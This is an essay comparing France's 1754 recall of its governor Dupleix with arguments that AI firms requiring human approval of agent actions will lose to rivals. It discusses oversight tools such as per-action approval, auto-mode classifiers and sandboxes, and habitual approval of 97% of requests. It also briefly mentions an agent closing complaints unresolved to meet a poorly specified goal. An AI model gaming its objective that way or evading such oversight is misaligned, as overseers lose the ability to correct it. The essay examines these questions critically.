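# Restraining one's own agents under competition, from Dupleix's recall to AI firms

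## What is the argument that restraint loses to a rival?

Governments and companies do most of their work through agents, the people and now machines that act for them and decide some matters on their own. The argument is that when two such organisations compete and only one restrains its agents, that one loses ground and eventually either abandons its restraint or loses its position.

In 1754 the French government recalled Joseph François Dupleix, the governor who had been building French power in southern India. Within seven years the British had taken Bengal and Pondicherry, the chief French settlement. Sir Alfred Lyall's chapter *The French in India under Dupleix*, from an older British history of India, describes French writers who accuse their government of giving up a contest it had nearly won, though Lyall thought they were wrong. Some people now apply the same reasoning to artificial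 intelligence (AI), arguing that a firm that makes its AI systems wait while a person checks each step will fall behind a firm that lets its systems run without these checks.

### Principals, agents and restraint

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do some work for it and delegates some authority to decide. Wherever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, the relationship has costs. The principal spends money on watching the agent, the agent spends money on giving assurances of good conduct, and some value is still lost because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have made.

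Dupleix was an agent in this sense, and his principals were the directors of the French East India Company in Paris and, behind them, the Crown. He became governor of Pondicherry in 1741 with supreme civil and military authority. Lyall's chapter *The French and English East India Companies* relates that when the directors ordered him to suspend spending on defensive works, pay the company's debts and attend to its trade, he went on fortifying the town. He also stood to gain personally. When his Indian allies later granted territory to the French, they included special allotments for Monsieur and Madame Dupleix.

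A modern case is Claude Code, an AI agent for programming made by the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself. A programmer describes what the software should do, and the agent works towards it by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. The principal is the programmer or the programmer's employer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, under the original default setting, the agent stops for approval before every file change and command, so nobody can start a large task and walk away.

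The governor and the coding agent go wrong for different reasons. Dupleix wanted things that his directors did not want. An AI agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, has no interests of its own, but goes wrong because the principal can never write the objective down completely and because the agent may act on information that the principal never sees. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious, saying that most present-day AI agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda and that this will probably change once agents act for many different people and organisations at once.

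Restraint here means any limit that a principal puts on its own agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual tools as specifying which actions the agent may take, requiring reports, and setting constraints that let the principal detect and correct deviations. All of these have drawbacks even without a competitor. Principal-agent theory is of limited help in working out what a competitor does with the time and room that restraint leaves open. Tom Davidson and a co-author found a similar limit in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They found that the big losses in one well-known AI risk scenario fall outside the principal-agent relationship, where the agency literature can't be used to assess how plausible they are.

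### The two companies around 1750

The French and British East India companies were chartered companies, meaning trading companies to which a state granted a monopoly and often the right to keep troops and make treaties. The historian John Shovlin, in *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’*, calls them the largest enterprises of their age. They governed fortified settlements under concessions from the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of most of India, but ruled little of the surrounding land. On the south-eastern coast, the French had their headquarters at Pondicherry and the British at Madras. By Lyall's account, the companies began with roughly equal resources in India, but their positions at home were very different. The French king had appointed his company's directors since 1723, and the company relied on state grants and monopolies. The British company managed its own affairs,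 and by 1750 it had provided the treasury with £4.2 million in loans and contributions.

Distance gave the governors of both companies wide discretion. A traveller from England was lucky to reach Madras in under four months, and the voyage could easily take six or eight, according to *The Nabobs of Madras*, by Henry Dodwell, who had charge of the Madras records. Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal, spent more than a year on his first voyage out. A governor who wrote home for instructions could expect to wait a year or so for the answer, during which the political situation could change. Mughal authority was failing, rival princes were fighting over the provinces, and a company that backed the wrong claimant stood to lose. Dupleix offered troops to Indian allies in return for territory, having told his superiors that trading profits could not cover the company's expenses. The directors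 learned of events long afterwards and not always fully. According to Dodwell's *Dupleix and Clive* (1920), they recalled him because they were tired of a war whose purposes nobody had ever explained to them.

Chartered companies had some control over their people. Many historians have held that they had none, but Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argue otherwise in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, using the case of the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded in North America. The company understood that its overseas managers might act opportunistically, and it used employment contracts, control systems and a social structure it had created to limit this. Companies therefore chose to give their agents some of the discretion they had.

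### The four premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an early statement of the AI version. In a scenario the paper labels speculative, people at first check the output of AI systems carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted". In a similar passage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions falls behind competitors who allow it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) connects the idea to older work on competition between states and quotes the maxim of MacInnes and colleagues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

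Dupleix made much the same argument when he later defended his wars. He said neutrality had been impossible, because if the French had refused to help the contending princes, the princes would have gone to the English, who would then have dominated the region. Shovlin observes that neither the French nor the English company wanted political domination in India, but each wanted even less to see the other achieve it.

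Written out in steps, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. Restraint makes an agent do less, or act later.
2. An unrestrained rival takes what the restrained agent leaves.
3. The rival's gain lasts.
4. The restrained side must therefore loosen its hold or disappear.

**Doing less, or acting later.** The best evidence would compare the same agent with and without the restraint, and coding agents nearly allow this. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, says that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several agents work in parallel. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that among business customers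 who adopted it, users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code).

That supports the premise, with some reservations. Teams chose whether to adopt the setting, so those that did may already have been more productive, and a proposed change is not yet a product that anyone uses. Anthropic also sells the tool. But the general point does not depend on one company's figures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine an AI agent's main attraction, its ability to operate by itself. The comparison is harder to make for a colonial governor, because an order that takes half a year to arrive, and that he may then ignore, does little to restrain him in practice.

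**Taking what the other side leaves.** Whether a rival can take what a restrained agent leaves depends a good deal on what the agent was going to get. Only one claimant could hold the throne of the Carnatic, the province around Madras and Pondicherry, and a prince whom the French turned away could try the British. Much of what firms do with AI agents leaves nothing for a rival to take. A firm that repairs its own accounting software a week late, for example, has not lost the repair to a competitor. Evidence that rivals take what others leave would be customers or contracts moving from slower firms to faster ones or, for the 1750s, British gains in places the French had left alone.

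The premise also holds only if the rival is unrestrained. Directors of both the French and English companies doubted that conquest would be profitable, and from June 1753 the companies spent nearly two years negotiating over a settlement under which both would stop.

Evidence on whether the gain from leaving agents unrestrained lasts has to cover years and specify whose gain it is. The British company won Bengal and kept it but did not stay profitable. Shovlin points out that a government bailout saved it from bankruptcy in 1773 and that it needed rescuing again in 1783. For AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a mechanism that would make early gains permanent: once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI just to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. But a slow firm may be able to buy the same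 tools two years later and catch up. An unrestrained agent may also do damage that reduces the gain, by an amount that depends on how much of the damage its own firm has to pay for.

**Loosening or disappearing.** The fourth premise is really the conclusion, but it also assumes that the restrained side has no other way out. That side might find a less burdensome way of checking its agents, have customers who will pay for caution, or bind its rival to the same limit by agreement or by law. Organisations that survived after long keeping a restraint that put them at a disadvantage would count against the premise, while those that dropped one would support it only if competition was the reason. Hendrycks does not consider the matter settled either, and proposes constraints on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

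### Three kinds of restraint

People who argue that restraint loses to a rival tend to merge several different measures under the word "restraint". *Minimal Oversight* (2026) divides a delegation into a principal, an agent, a scope (the set of tasks the agent may perform) and a corrector, who reviews some of the agent's work and fixes errors. A principal can exercise restraint by replacing the agent, shrinking the scope, or giving the corrector more to do.

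A principal who removes an agent loses the agent's knowledge and connections, which could be substantial when the agent was a governor who had dealt with Indian princes for a decade. But the successor can act just as quickly, so the loss does not grow with the number of decisions that follow.

Narrowing an agent's mandate rules out a whole class of actions but does not affect the rest. A governor who may no longer hire out troops can still buy cloth on the day it comes to market. Claude Code's equivalent is the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the agent's tools cannot do dangerous things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. The agent works at full speed inside the sandbox, but the principal loses every action outside it, and a rival may or may not want those actions.

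Requiring approval before each action rules nothing out in advance, but it delays every action, so the total delay grows as the agent does more. Human review speed, the rate at which people can check actions before they take effect, then limits how fast the agent can work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats it as crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Fortune (2026), reporting from a technology conference in Aspen, asked what happens when keeping a "human in the loop" is not possible.

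People can also check an agent's requests less carefully over time, even though the agent still has to wait for their approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also takes the figure as a sign that review can become habitual. Requiring approval therefore delays every request users see and stops about 3% of them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the 3% contains and on what people approve by mistake.

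The recall of Dupleix combined removal with a narrower mandate. His replacement, Godeheu, took over at Pondicherry and signed a provisional treaty under which both companies agreed to stop seeking territory and to keep out of local wars. Nobody asked him to get approval from Paris before each decision. Human review of AI agents restrains by approval and leaves the agent's mandate as wide as before. So even if France did lose an empire because of the recall, that would show the harm of giving up a whole class of action and offer little evidence about the effects of delay. The closest modern parallel to 1754 would be a firm that withdrew a successful AI agent and forbade its replacement to do the same sort of work.

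## Why did France recall Dupleix?

The recall ended a policy that Dupleix had built piecemeal over about five years, largely without instructions. The policy grew out of a shortage of money. The French company sold few European goods in India. According to Hamont's admiring biography, *Un essai d’empire français dans l’Inde au dix-huitième siècle*, it bought its yearly cargoes of Indian goods with funds sent from France, so its settlements ran short of cash whenever the ships were late. During the war of 1744–48, a British squadron kept the money from arriving at all. Dodwell relates that by May 1748 Dupleix was desperate enough to imprison the son of an Indian fort commander who had promised him a loan of a lakh of rupees (100,000) and failed to produce it.

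### Soldiers in return for land

The fort commander was related to Chanda Sahib, who had once held the southern city of Trichinopoly and whose family lived at Pondicherry. The Marathas, a Hindu power from western India, released Chanda Sahib in 1748 after holding him prisoner for about eight years, and he set out to win the throne of the Carnatic.

Dupleix began by lending soldiers to Chanda Sahib, who agreed to pay the wages of some 2,000 sepoys, Indian infantry in French service, from March 1749. The French company therefore stopped paying them months before they fought. In July another 500 European and African soldiers marched with them. On 3 August, at Ambur, the combined army defeated and killed the reigning nawab, or provincial governor.

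The new nawab then paid the agreed price in land, including two districts near Pondicherry. Chanda Sahib's ally Muzaffar Jang was claiming the Deccan, the much larger territory to which the Carnatic belonged, and he added the port of Masulipatam and the district of Bahur. Taxes from such grants were supposed to pay for the troops, and anything left over could buy cloth for Europe. When Dupleix later reported a grant of the whole Carnatic revenue, he told his directors that they would no longer need to send money to India for their cargoes.

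The first of these bargains was much like one the British had recently made. From Fort St David, their settlement just south of Pondicherry, they had agreed to put a pretender on the throne of Tanjore in return for a small coastal fort and their expenses. Dodwell sees no difference in principle between the two deals. At this stage Dupleix wanted a friendly nawab and a little more territory around his town. His aims grew after December 1750, when conspirators killed the ruler of the Deccan and Muzaffar Jang took his place. At Pondicherry the new ruler named Dupleix his deputy for everything south of the river Kistna, which was most of southern India. Dupleix sent an able officer, Bussy, with 300 Europeans and 1,800 sepoys to escort Muzaffar Jang to his capital. Muzaffar Jang died in a fight on the way. Bussy helped install a successor, who confirmed Dupleix's appointment and made the French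 further grants each time they talked of going home.

The arrangement paid for itself only if the claimant won quickly and stayed in possession. Until then, the land he was offering belonged to somebody else. The dead nawab's son, Muhammad Ali, had escaped to Trichinopoly and could look for European soldiers of his own. The British soon provided them, because the district of Bahur included the villages immediately around Fort St David, and the British council there feared that the French meant to cut off its trade with the interior.

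Dupleix defended the policy on two grounds, that trading profits were poor and that the British might help the princes if he did not. The British expedition to Tanjore gives the second argument some support, but Dupleix's letters from 1750 suggest that he was not thinking this way when he started. He wrote to the governor of Fort St David in surprise and indignation at British help for Muhammad Ali, protesting that Europeans had never intervened in a quarrel between another European nation and an Indian power. He had kept out of Tanjore, and he expected the British to keep out of the Carnatic. If he had gone to war to forestall the British, he would have expected them to oppose him, so he seems to have found this argument afterwards.

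### The surrender at Trichinopoly

In 1751 Chanda Sahib and the French advanced on Trichinopoly to finish off Muhammad Ali. The French commander only fired on the town, so Dupleix replaced him with a younger officer named Law, who had orders to end the campaign quickly but too few men to surround the city. Clive then occupied Arcot, the capital of the Carnatic, with about 210 European soldiers and a few sepoys. Chanda Sahib needed the district's revenue, so he sent troops to recover it. Law complained that this had taken 5,000 men from him and left him with 6,800.

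In April 1752 Stringer Lawrence, who commanded the British company's troops, reached Trichinopoly with 400 more Europeans. Law withdrew to Srirangam, an island between two rivers, and the British divided their army to hold both banks. They took his main store of grain and shelled Chanda Sahib's camp until most of his hungry and unpaid troops left. At one point the northern river was too high for Clive to cross and help Lawrence, who had 400 Europeans to Law's 800, but Law did not try to break out. A relief column from Pondicherry surrendered on 9 June. Chanda Sahib tried to escape by trusting the commander of the Tanjore troops on the British side, who had sworn to let him through but took him prisoner. On 14 June his enemies beheaded him, and Law's army surrendered to a British detachment.

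Dupleix had lost some 600 French soldiers and the prince whose taxes were to pay for them. Only recruits remained to defend Pondicherry, and Dodwell thinks Dupleix could not have held it for a week if France and Britain had not been formally at peace in Europe.

Dupleix went on fighting for two more years. When he raised the possibility of peace, he insisted that the British first release all their prisoners, which would have restored his army before he committed to anything. He received fresh troops in July 1752, but Lawrence beat them at Bahur in September. Dupleix then persuaded the state of Mysore to pay for another siege of Trichinopoly, with four lakhs of rupees up front and eleven more when the city fell. A night assault late in 1753 got 600 men inside the outer wall, but grapeshot broke their ladders, and he lost over 400 men killed, wounded or captured.

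Troop numbers do not support the claim by Dupleix's defenders that neglect at home caused these failures. Between 1750 and 1753 about 2,500 recruits reached him from France. The British at Madras received 1,258 from England, kept some 600 more bound for Bengal, and borrowed fewer than 300 from their other settlements. The French also started with the larger garrison, 1,200 Europeans to the British 800. Many of Dupleix's recruits were poor soldiers, some straight from prison, but the British company raised its men in much the same way.

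### What Paris knew

Dupleix's superiors were at first pleased with him. They welcomed the news of Chanda Sahib's victory, which seemed to promise favours for French trade, and the next year's news did not shake their confidence. Each year from 1749 to 1751, his letters understated how much of an obstacle the British were, and he kept promising an early peace. The news of Law's surrender therefore shocked Paris much more than it would have if Dupleix had prepared his superiors for a hard war.

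Dupleix also assured the company that the war was costing it nothing. He concealed what he collected and spent in the Carnatic, but Dodwell made a rough estimate from figures Dupleix later published, in which any errors are probably in his favour. Between June 1748 and April 1754 Pondicherry kept 63 lakhs of rupees in bullion and received a net 41½ lakhs in goods. It sent home cargoes worth 62½ lakhs, so about 42 lakhs stayed behind. Some of this paid off debts from the previous war. After subtracting those payments and adding the settlement's old revenues, Dodwell estimates that Pondicherry spent 7 lakhs a year, when it normally spent a little over 2. The difference of nearly 5 lakhs a year went on the war, and would have bought the company almost half as many goods again.

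Dupleix's policy was meant to spare the company's trading capital, but it was using that capital up. The British were spending 11 or 12 lakhs a year on the war, and the Carnatic was too poor to support a war on that scale. Chanda Sahib and Dupleix controlled its revenues undisturbed for less than a year. In the Deccan, after Bussy's force had emptied the local treasuries, it barely covered its costs.

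Individual officers did much better financially than the company. Bussy received a present of 400,000 rupees before he set out, and his pay was 1,200 rupees a month when an ordinary captain in the company's service earned about 36. A French surgeon reported in 1752 that Dupleix's stepson had come back from the Deccan with 40,000 gold rupees, each worth 16 silver ones. French rules had forbidden the company's servants to accept private presents since 1685, and the Crown repeated the ban in decrees of June 1750 and December 1751. Dupleix's predecessor had asked permission before he benefited from three villages that a nawab gave him. Dupleix responded to the ban by accusing the company of wanting the rewards of other men's courage for itself. Paris let him keep the income of one district, but his tone damaged his standing with both the company and the minister. The other officers hid what they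 took. Many people in France came to believe that a nawab's presents had more influence at Pondicherry than the directors' orders.

Dupleix put much of his own money into the war, so it would be unfair to call him only a profiteer. According to WEHD's *Joseph Francois Dupleix*, the company later denied owing him anything for this.

Shovlin quotes a 1752 letter in which the royal commissioner of the French company gave Dupleix a clear order. The company did not wish to become a political power in India and wanted only a few settlements to protect its trade. "No more victories! No more conquests!" the commissioner wrote, asking instead for plenty of merchandise and a somewhat larger dividend. Yet at a peace conference with the British in January 1754, Dupleix's deputies still produced documents appointing him governor of the south. Dupleix did not expect the British to accept them. A few days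 earlier, he had told Bussy that he preferred the war to go on because it kept the British too busy to interfere in the Deccan.

### Who made the decision

By then his superiors had already decided to recall him, but accounts differ on who made the decision. Shovlin writes that the French directors removed him, and Dodwell's introduction says that the company recalled him. Dodwell is more exact in his chapter on the recall, where he follows the French historian Prosper Cultru in attributing the decision to the ministry, particularly Machault, the minister responsible. He adds that nobody even informed the directors.

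Hamont describes the governor as the company's employee, whom it could replace without referring the matter to the king. But the known facts of the recall point to the ministry. The French ambassador in London promised that Dupleix would go, and Machault sent Godeheu to replace him. According to WEHD, the government's orders allowed for Dupleix's arrest if necessary. Dodwell's version is more likely than Shovlin's, because Dodwell addresses the question directly and cites archival work on it, while Shovlin's piece is a short article for general readers and may use "the French directors" only as shorthand. The directors would not necessarily have objected, since they had lost faith in Dupleix after Law's surrender and had sent envoys to London to look for a settlement.

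The British had asked for Dupleix's recall, and he had given them their best evidence against him. In February 1752 he wrote a long letter to Thomas Saunders, the governor of Madras, to prove that British opposition to him was unjust. (The letter is one of the two documents on which Martineau (1927) based *La Politique de Dupleix*.) Dupleix was proud enough of it to suggest that Paris forward a copy to the British directors. Paris did, and in January 1753 the directors passed it to their own government, commenting that there would be no peace on the coast while Dupleix remained there.

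The British ambassador in Paris then asked whether Louis XV approved of his governor's conduct. Saint-Contest, the French foreign minister, said that the king did not, and that Dupleix had orders to behave like the head of a trading company. The British company seems to have demanded Dupleix's recall only in conversation. On 27 June 1753 the French ambassador told the Duke of Newcastle, "between ourselves", that the company could drop the article about Dupleix. Dodwell infers that Machault had agreed to the recall but did not want to be seen taking orders from London.

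France recalled Dupleix without getting a British recall in return. Dupleix later claimed that the British had offered to recall their own governor, Saunders, in exchange, and many writers repeated the story. But Cultru found no support for it in the French archives, and Dodwell, who found none in the British ones, concludes that nobody ever proposed to recall Saunders.

### Principle or retreat?

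The decision was partly a matter of principle. The commissioner's letter of 1752 was probably written before anyone in France knew of Law's surrender, because news took so long to arrive by ship. The decrees against presents certainly came before the surrender. People in both Paris and London also judged tropical settlements by their trade, so a governor who neglected trade for conquest was always going to need a strong justification.

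For two years, though, Dupleix's success had excused his conduct. Then the cost grew, and by March 1752 people in Paris were already talking of bankruptcy for the company, whose shares were hard to sell. Law's surrender followed, and it became clear that Dupleix could not pursue his plans without fighting the British, who would never let their chief commercial rival govern the country that supplied their cloth. Both governments feared that the fighting would start a war in Europe.

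The French did not give up everything Dupleix had won. In the London talks the company was willing to give up his claim to rule the south, but it refused to part with Masulipatam and a neighbouring district, which brought in revenue. Godeheu sailed with 2,000 soldiers. Dodwell argues that the company wanted the advantages of Dupleix's conduct without its inconveniences, which fits the evidence better than the view that it had converted to peaceful trade.

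France therefore recalled Dupleix mainly to get out of an expensive war that was going badly and might spread. Dodwell thinks that if Bussy's troops had been at Trichinopoly instead of in the Deccan, the French would have had the better of the fighting in the south and Dupleix might have kept his post. If Dodwell is right, Paris would have tolerated much more conquest from a governor who was winning.

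## Did the recall hand India to the British?

France lost no territory in India through the recall itself. Dodwell shows that when Britain and France went to war in 1756, the French still held everything they had held on the day Dupleix gave up his post. They lost it over the next five years, mostly to British royal troops and fleets, in a war whose first clashes were in North America. The recall had some bearing on that defeat, more because of where the truce left each side's soldiers than because of anything France gave up.

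### What the provisional treaty changed

Godeheu reached Pondicherry in August 1754 with 2,000 soldiers and orders to settle with the British amicably if he could. For a few weeks he had far more men than they did. He released a company of Swiss troops whom Dupleix had captured at sea and proposed a truce, then withdrew the proposal at the end of the month. In September a British squadron under Admiral Watson brought some 900 royal troops to the coast, and Godeheu again proposed a truce, which began on 11 October.

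The two sides found it harder to agree about the north, where the French held Masulipatam and the Northern Circars, a long strip of coast that Salabat Jang, the ruler of the Deccan, had granted to Bussy to pay his troops. Godeheu claimed every district unless the British could prove that it affected their interests. The Madras council called these "unbounded pretensions". Just before a conference was due to open, he withdrew, saying that the matter could only be decided in Europe. The British refused to extend the truce on that basis and sent two deputies to Pondicherry for a final answer. At the end of December, Godeheu accepted the British terms.

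In the provisional treaty, the companies agreed to give up expansion and local wars and to hold equal possessions, both in the Carnatic and in the north, where the French had much more to lose. According to Lyall, the French also tacitly accepted Muhammad Ali as nawab of the Carnatic, which undid the arrangement on which Dupleix had built everything else. The French gave up a lot on paper, but neither side had to hand anything over until the authorities in Europe approved the terms, a condition the British directors themselves had insisted on.

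So no French garrison left its post, and Bussy stayed with Salabat Jang on the same terms. The French kept lands with a stated revenue of 68 lakhs of rupees a year, although collections in such districts usually fell well short of that. They also no longer had to pay for a war against the British.

Godeheu meant it to work this way. The day before he signed, he told Bussy not to worry about anything in the treaty, "for it is only intended to gain time", and added that the French must put themselves in a position not to lose an inch of territory. He had reason to reassure Bussy, a subordinate whose districts he had just promised to share, but his conduct fits the letter. Dodwell concludes that Godeheu had left the French company free to decide later whether to give up its gains or send enough troops to defend them.

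The Madras council accepted a treaty that gave it so little partly because the directors had ordered it to make one, and partly because Saunders did not expect to win. He told London that the French had far more influence with the Indian powers and a stronger army, particularly in Indian cavalry, which could raid the British districts. Robert Orme, who sat on the Madras council and later wrote a long history of the war, thought the British troops were so much better that they would certainly have won if the fighting had continued. Lyall reports both opinions and says each side had about 2,000 Europeans. Neither opinion settles which side would have won, because Saunders had to justify the treaty to his employers and Orme published after the British had won.

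Historians also disagree about whether the treaty ever came into force. Lyall says in passing that the two sides ratified it, while Shovlin says they never did, because clashes between French and British forces in America overtook the negotiations. Shovlin is almost certainly right. Ratification would have obliged the French to give up a large part of the northern coast, and Bussy was still taxing the whole coast in 1757. In 1755 the British councils at Bombay and Madras argued about what the truce allowed, which would have been odd if a final treaty had replaced it. Lyall also writes that the treaty left the French with much more territory than the British, which was true of the interim position, but the articles themselves called for equality.

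### Did the British press ahead?

During the eighteen months after the treaty, both companies held back in some places and advanced in others. If restraint had lost France its place in India, we would instead expect the British to have kept expanding while the French stood still.

In 1754, while the talks in Europe were held up over the northern districts, the British company decided to attack Bussy in alliance with Balaji Rao, the principal Maratha leader. The troops might march from Bombay, the east coast or both. Clive, who was about to return to India, was second choice to command them. According to Dodwell, he landed at Bombay in 1755 with 300 to 400 of the king's infantry and three companies of gunners.

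The company's orders arrived in September. Bourchier, the president at Bombay, wrote to Madras that he supposed the truce ruled out any attack on the French, so he had not approached Balaji Rao. Pigot, who had succeeded Saunders at Madras, and his council disagreed. They pointed out that the truce did not mention the Deccan, as Godeheu later admitted, and argued that if the French could help Salabat Jang in a war, the British could help his enemy. Bombay still refused, and instead sent Watson and Clive against Gheriah, the stronghold of pirates who had long preyed on shipping along that coast.

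Bourchier gave the truce as his reason, but Dodwell puts more weight on local self-interest. Orme complained at the time that the directors would see a Deccan expedition only as help for Madras, so the governor of Bombay would get little credit for it. Whatever the motives, a British council decided not to attack the French even though it had the men, the orders and the commander to do so.

The Madras council was less cautious in the Carnatic. In 1755 it sent troops to raise revenue in Madura and Tinnevelly, districts in the far south that Muhammad Ali claimed as part of his province. It also threatened Murtaza Ali, who held the fort of Vellore and whom Dupleix had made his deputy in the Carnatic. Leyrit, the new governor of Pondicherry, protested that the British were conquering country that belonged to his ally, the king of Mysore. Pigot replied that neither the French nor the Mysoreans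 had set foot there during the war, which Dodwell thought was true. In January 1756 Leyrit threatened to march if the British attacked Vellore.

This is the best evidence that the British pressed on while the French were under restraint, and it shows that the British at Madras used the truce to extend their ally's control. But the French were doing similar things. They entered lands near Trichinopoly that, by the British account, had always been subject to Muhammad Ali. The companies appointed commissioners to decide who held what, but they quarrelled so badly that their superiors recalled them after two months to let their tempers cool. When the commissioners met again four months later, they did no better.

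Paris had removed Dupleix but left Bussy in place, the officer who was best at what Dupleix had been doing. Bussy was more active than anyone. In 1755 he went with Salabat Jang to Mysore to collect tribute and helped settle the amount at 52 lakhs, 27 of them in cash. On the last day of the year he wrote to the French minister of war to propose an alliance with the Mughal emperor against the Marathas, but the British intercepted the letter.

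Bussy eventually lost his position because of opposition at Salabat Jang's court, not because of the treaty. Nobles there resented the French and the cost of paying them, and in May 1756 they persuaded Salabat Jang to dismiss him. The French withdrew to a walled garden at Hyderabad and held out until reinforcements from Pondicherry and Masulipatam reached them in August. Salabat Jang then took Bussy back. Salabat Jang had meanwhile asked Madras for British troops to replace the French, and the council had agreed to send 400 Europeans, but they had not yet left when bad news arrived from Bengal.

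### From Calcutta to Pondicherry, 1756–61

Siraj-ud-daula, the young nawab of Bengal, captured Calcutta on 20 June 1756. He had told the British to undo recent work on their fortifications, and they had answered that they must be ready for a French fleet. Dodwell argues that this reply frightened him because, in the south, two Muslim rulers had died fighting the French or their allies and a third depended on French troops. The nawab threatened the French and Dutch in Bengal at the same time, which supports this reading, though Dodwell admits that nobody can be sure how much the southern wars influenced him.

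Those wars had made Calcutta easier to take. Madras had kept so many of Bengal's recruits to fight Dupleix that Calcutta's garrison was down to 190 men.

**Recovering Calcutta.** The Madras council decided on its own authority to send an army to retake Calcutta. Some members objected that news of war with France was likely to arrive at any moment and that Madras would then need its soldiers. Orme answered that a small force would weaken Madras without recovering Calcutta, and the council agreed to send all it could spare. Clive sailed in October with 800 Europeans and 1,000 sepoys, escorted by Watson's squadron. In military matters he answered to Madras, not to the Bengal council he was going to rescue. The directors in London strongly disliked this arrangement, but Clive had already overthrown the nawab by the time they wrote to say so on 3 August 1757.

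Clive's troops retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757. News of war between Britain and France reached Bengal at about the same time, endangering the French settlement at Chandernagore, a short way up the river.

**Chandernagore.** The British first offered the French neutrality in Bengal if they would join in fighting the nawab, and then offered it without that condition. The French did not answer until 21 February. The British committee at Calcutta was ready to recommend a treaty, but Watson would accept only one that took effect at once, which the council at Chandernagore did not have the power to make. Talks broke down in early March. Clive obtained very ambiguous permission from the nawab, attacked, and took Chandernagore on 23 March after Watson's ships had bombarded it for three hours.

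Restraint may have hurt the French here. If Chandernagore had been able to sign a binding agreement, it might have stayed neutral. If Leyrit had sent it troops, the French could have fought beside the nawab while Clive's army was still small. Leyrit later explained that he had orders from Europe not to take an active part in Bengal. He also said that he had sent his spare men to Bussy and had no ships to carry any others. Dodwell finds the lack of men the more convincing excuse, which would mean that Dupleix's adventure in the Deccan left Chandernagore undefended. But Leyrit was defending his own record, and the orders may have mattered more than Dodwell allows.

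**Plassey.** The British next moved against an Indian ruler, and nobody in London had authorised it. Clive knew that Madras might call him back to fight the French, and he did not trust the nawab to leave Calcutta alone after Clive left. On 1 May 1757 he and the Select Committee at Calcutta agreed to join a plot by the nawab's own bankers and officers to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, a senior commander.

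Clive marched in June with 800 Europeans and 2,200 sepoys, while the nawab had some 50,000 cavalry at Plassey. Mir Jafar's messages were so vague that Clive asked the committee for directions, but he crossed the river before its answer could reach him. On 23 June, after exchanging artillery fire, the British stormed part of the nawab's defences. The nawab fled on the advice of one of the plotters, and his army broke up. The British now had a ruler in Bengal who owed them his throne, much as Bussy had in the Deccan.

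**The Northern Circars.** From here on, the British took places from the French in open war, though the French had been attacking too. In June 1757 Bussy captured Vizagapatam, the only fortified British post in the Circars. The next year the Comte de Lally, who had come from France with large forces to command in India, ordered Bussy south with every man he could spare from the defence of Masulipatam. Clive, by then governor in Bengal, sent half his troops to the Circars under Colonel Forde. They beat the French and took Masulipatam, and Salabat Jang ceded to the British the coastal provinces that had been paying for Bussy's army.

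**Wandiwash and Pondicherry.** By this stage both governments had largely taken over the fighting from their companies, which could no longer afford it. Lally captured Fort St David in 1758 and besieged Madras, but failed to take it. In January 1760 Eyre Coote defeated him at Wandiwash, and a year later Pondicherry surrendered after a long blockade. Money from Bengal had kept the Madras army in the field. The French islands in the Indian Ocean, where French squadrons had to take on food, had also lost their grain supply when Chandernagore fell.

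British commanders in India used wide discretion in these years, and at Plassey they used it to seize control of Bengal without asking London. But the French had never tried to rule Bengal, so the recall did not create an opening for the British there. In the Carnatic and on the northern coast, the British took by force what the French had been trying to keep.

### What the historians disagree about

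Lyall quotes Xavier Raymond, one of the French writers who blame their government for the loss of India. Raymond held that England conquered the country simply by following the path that French genius had opened. Clive wrote something similar in 1762, that the British had achieved against the French "exactly everything that the French intended to accomplish for themselves against us".

Colonel Malleson, a British historian, was also sympathetic to Dupleix. In Dodwell's summary, Malleson believed that Paris supported Dupleix less well than London supported Saunders, and that Lally ruined the French cause by calling Bussy out of the Deccan.

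The claim about support fails because Dupleix received more recruits than his rivals. In July 1754 Saunders complained that the French usually sent out twice as many as the British company did. Only 500 of the roughly 1,800 British recruits were Swiss, although some writers have replied that the British recruits were Swiss professionals or picked veterans. Dodwell thinks the strict discipline that Lawrence imposed on his men and officers mattered more.

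Malleson has a better case on Bussy, since the Circars fell soon after he left. Dodwell replies that the Deccan was not worth holding. In 1757 Bussy persuaded local landholders to promise 41 lakhs in revenue, his highest figure, yet he left claiming that the company owed him large sums he had advanced to his troops. On this view, Lally gave up a possession that had at best covered its costs so that he could strengthen his army where the war would be decided. He lost there anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference a few hundred more men at Hyderabad would have made.

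Lyall himself attributes Britain's success in India to sea power. In 1755 France had 67 ships of the line and 31 frigates, while Britain had 131 men-of-war and 81 frigates. Madras and Pondicherry both stood on open coast, where an enemy fleet could attack them, and all their European soldiers had to come by sea. No state could keep an empire in India without protecting that route, however well its governor managed the local princes. Lyall cites the French historian Marion, who argued that keeping Dupleix would not have materially changed the outcome. Marion was defending Machault, the minister behind the recall, but he had studied French finances in those years and knew how little money there was.

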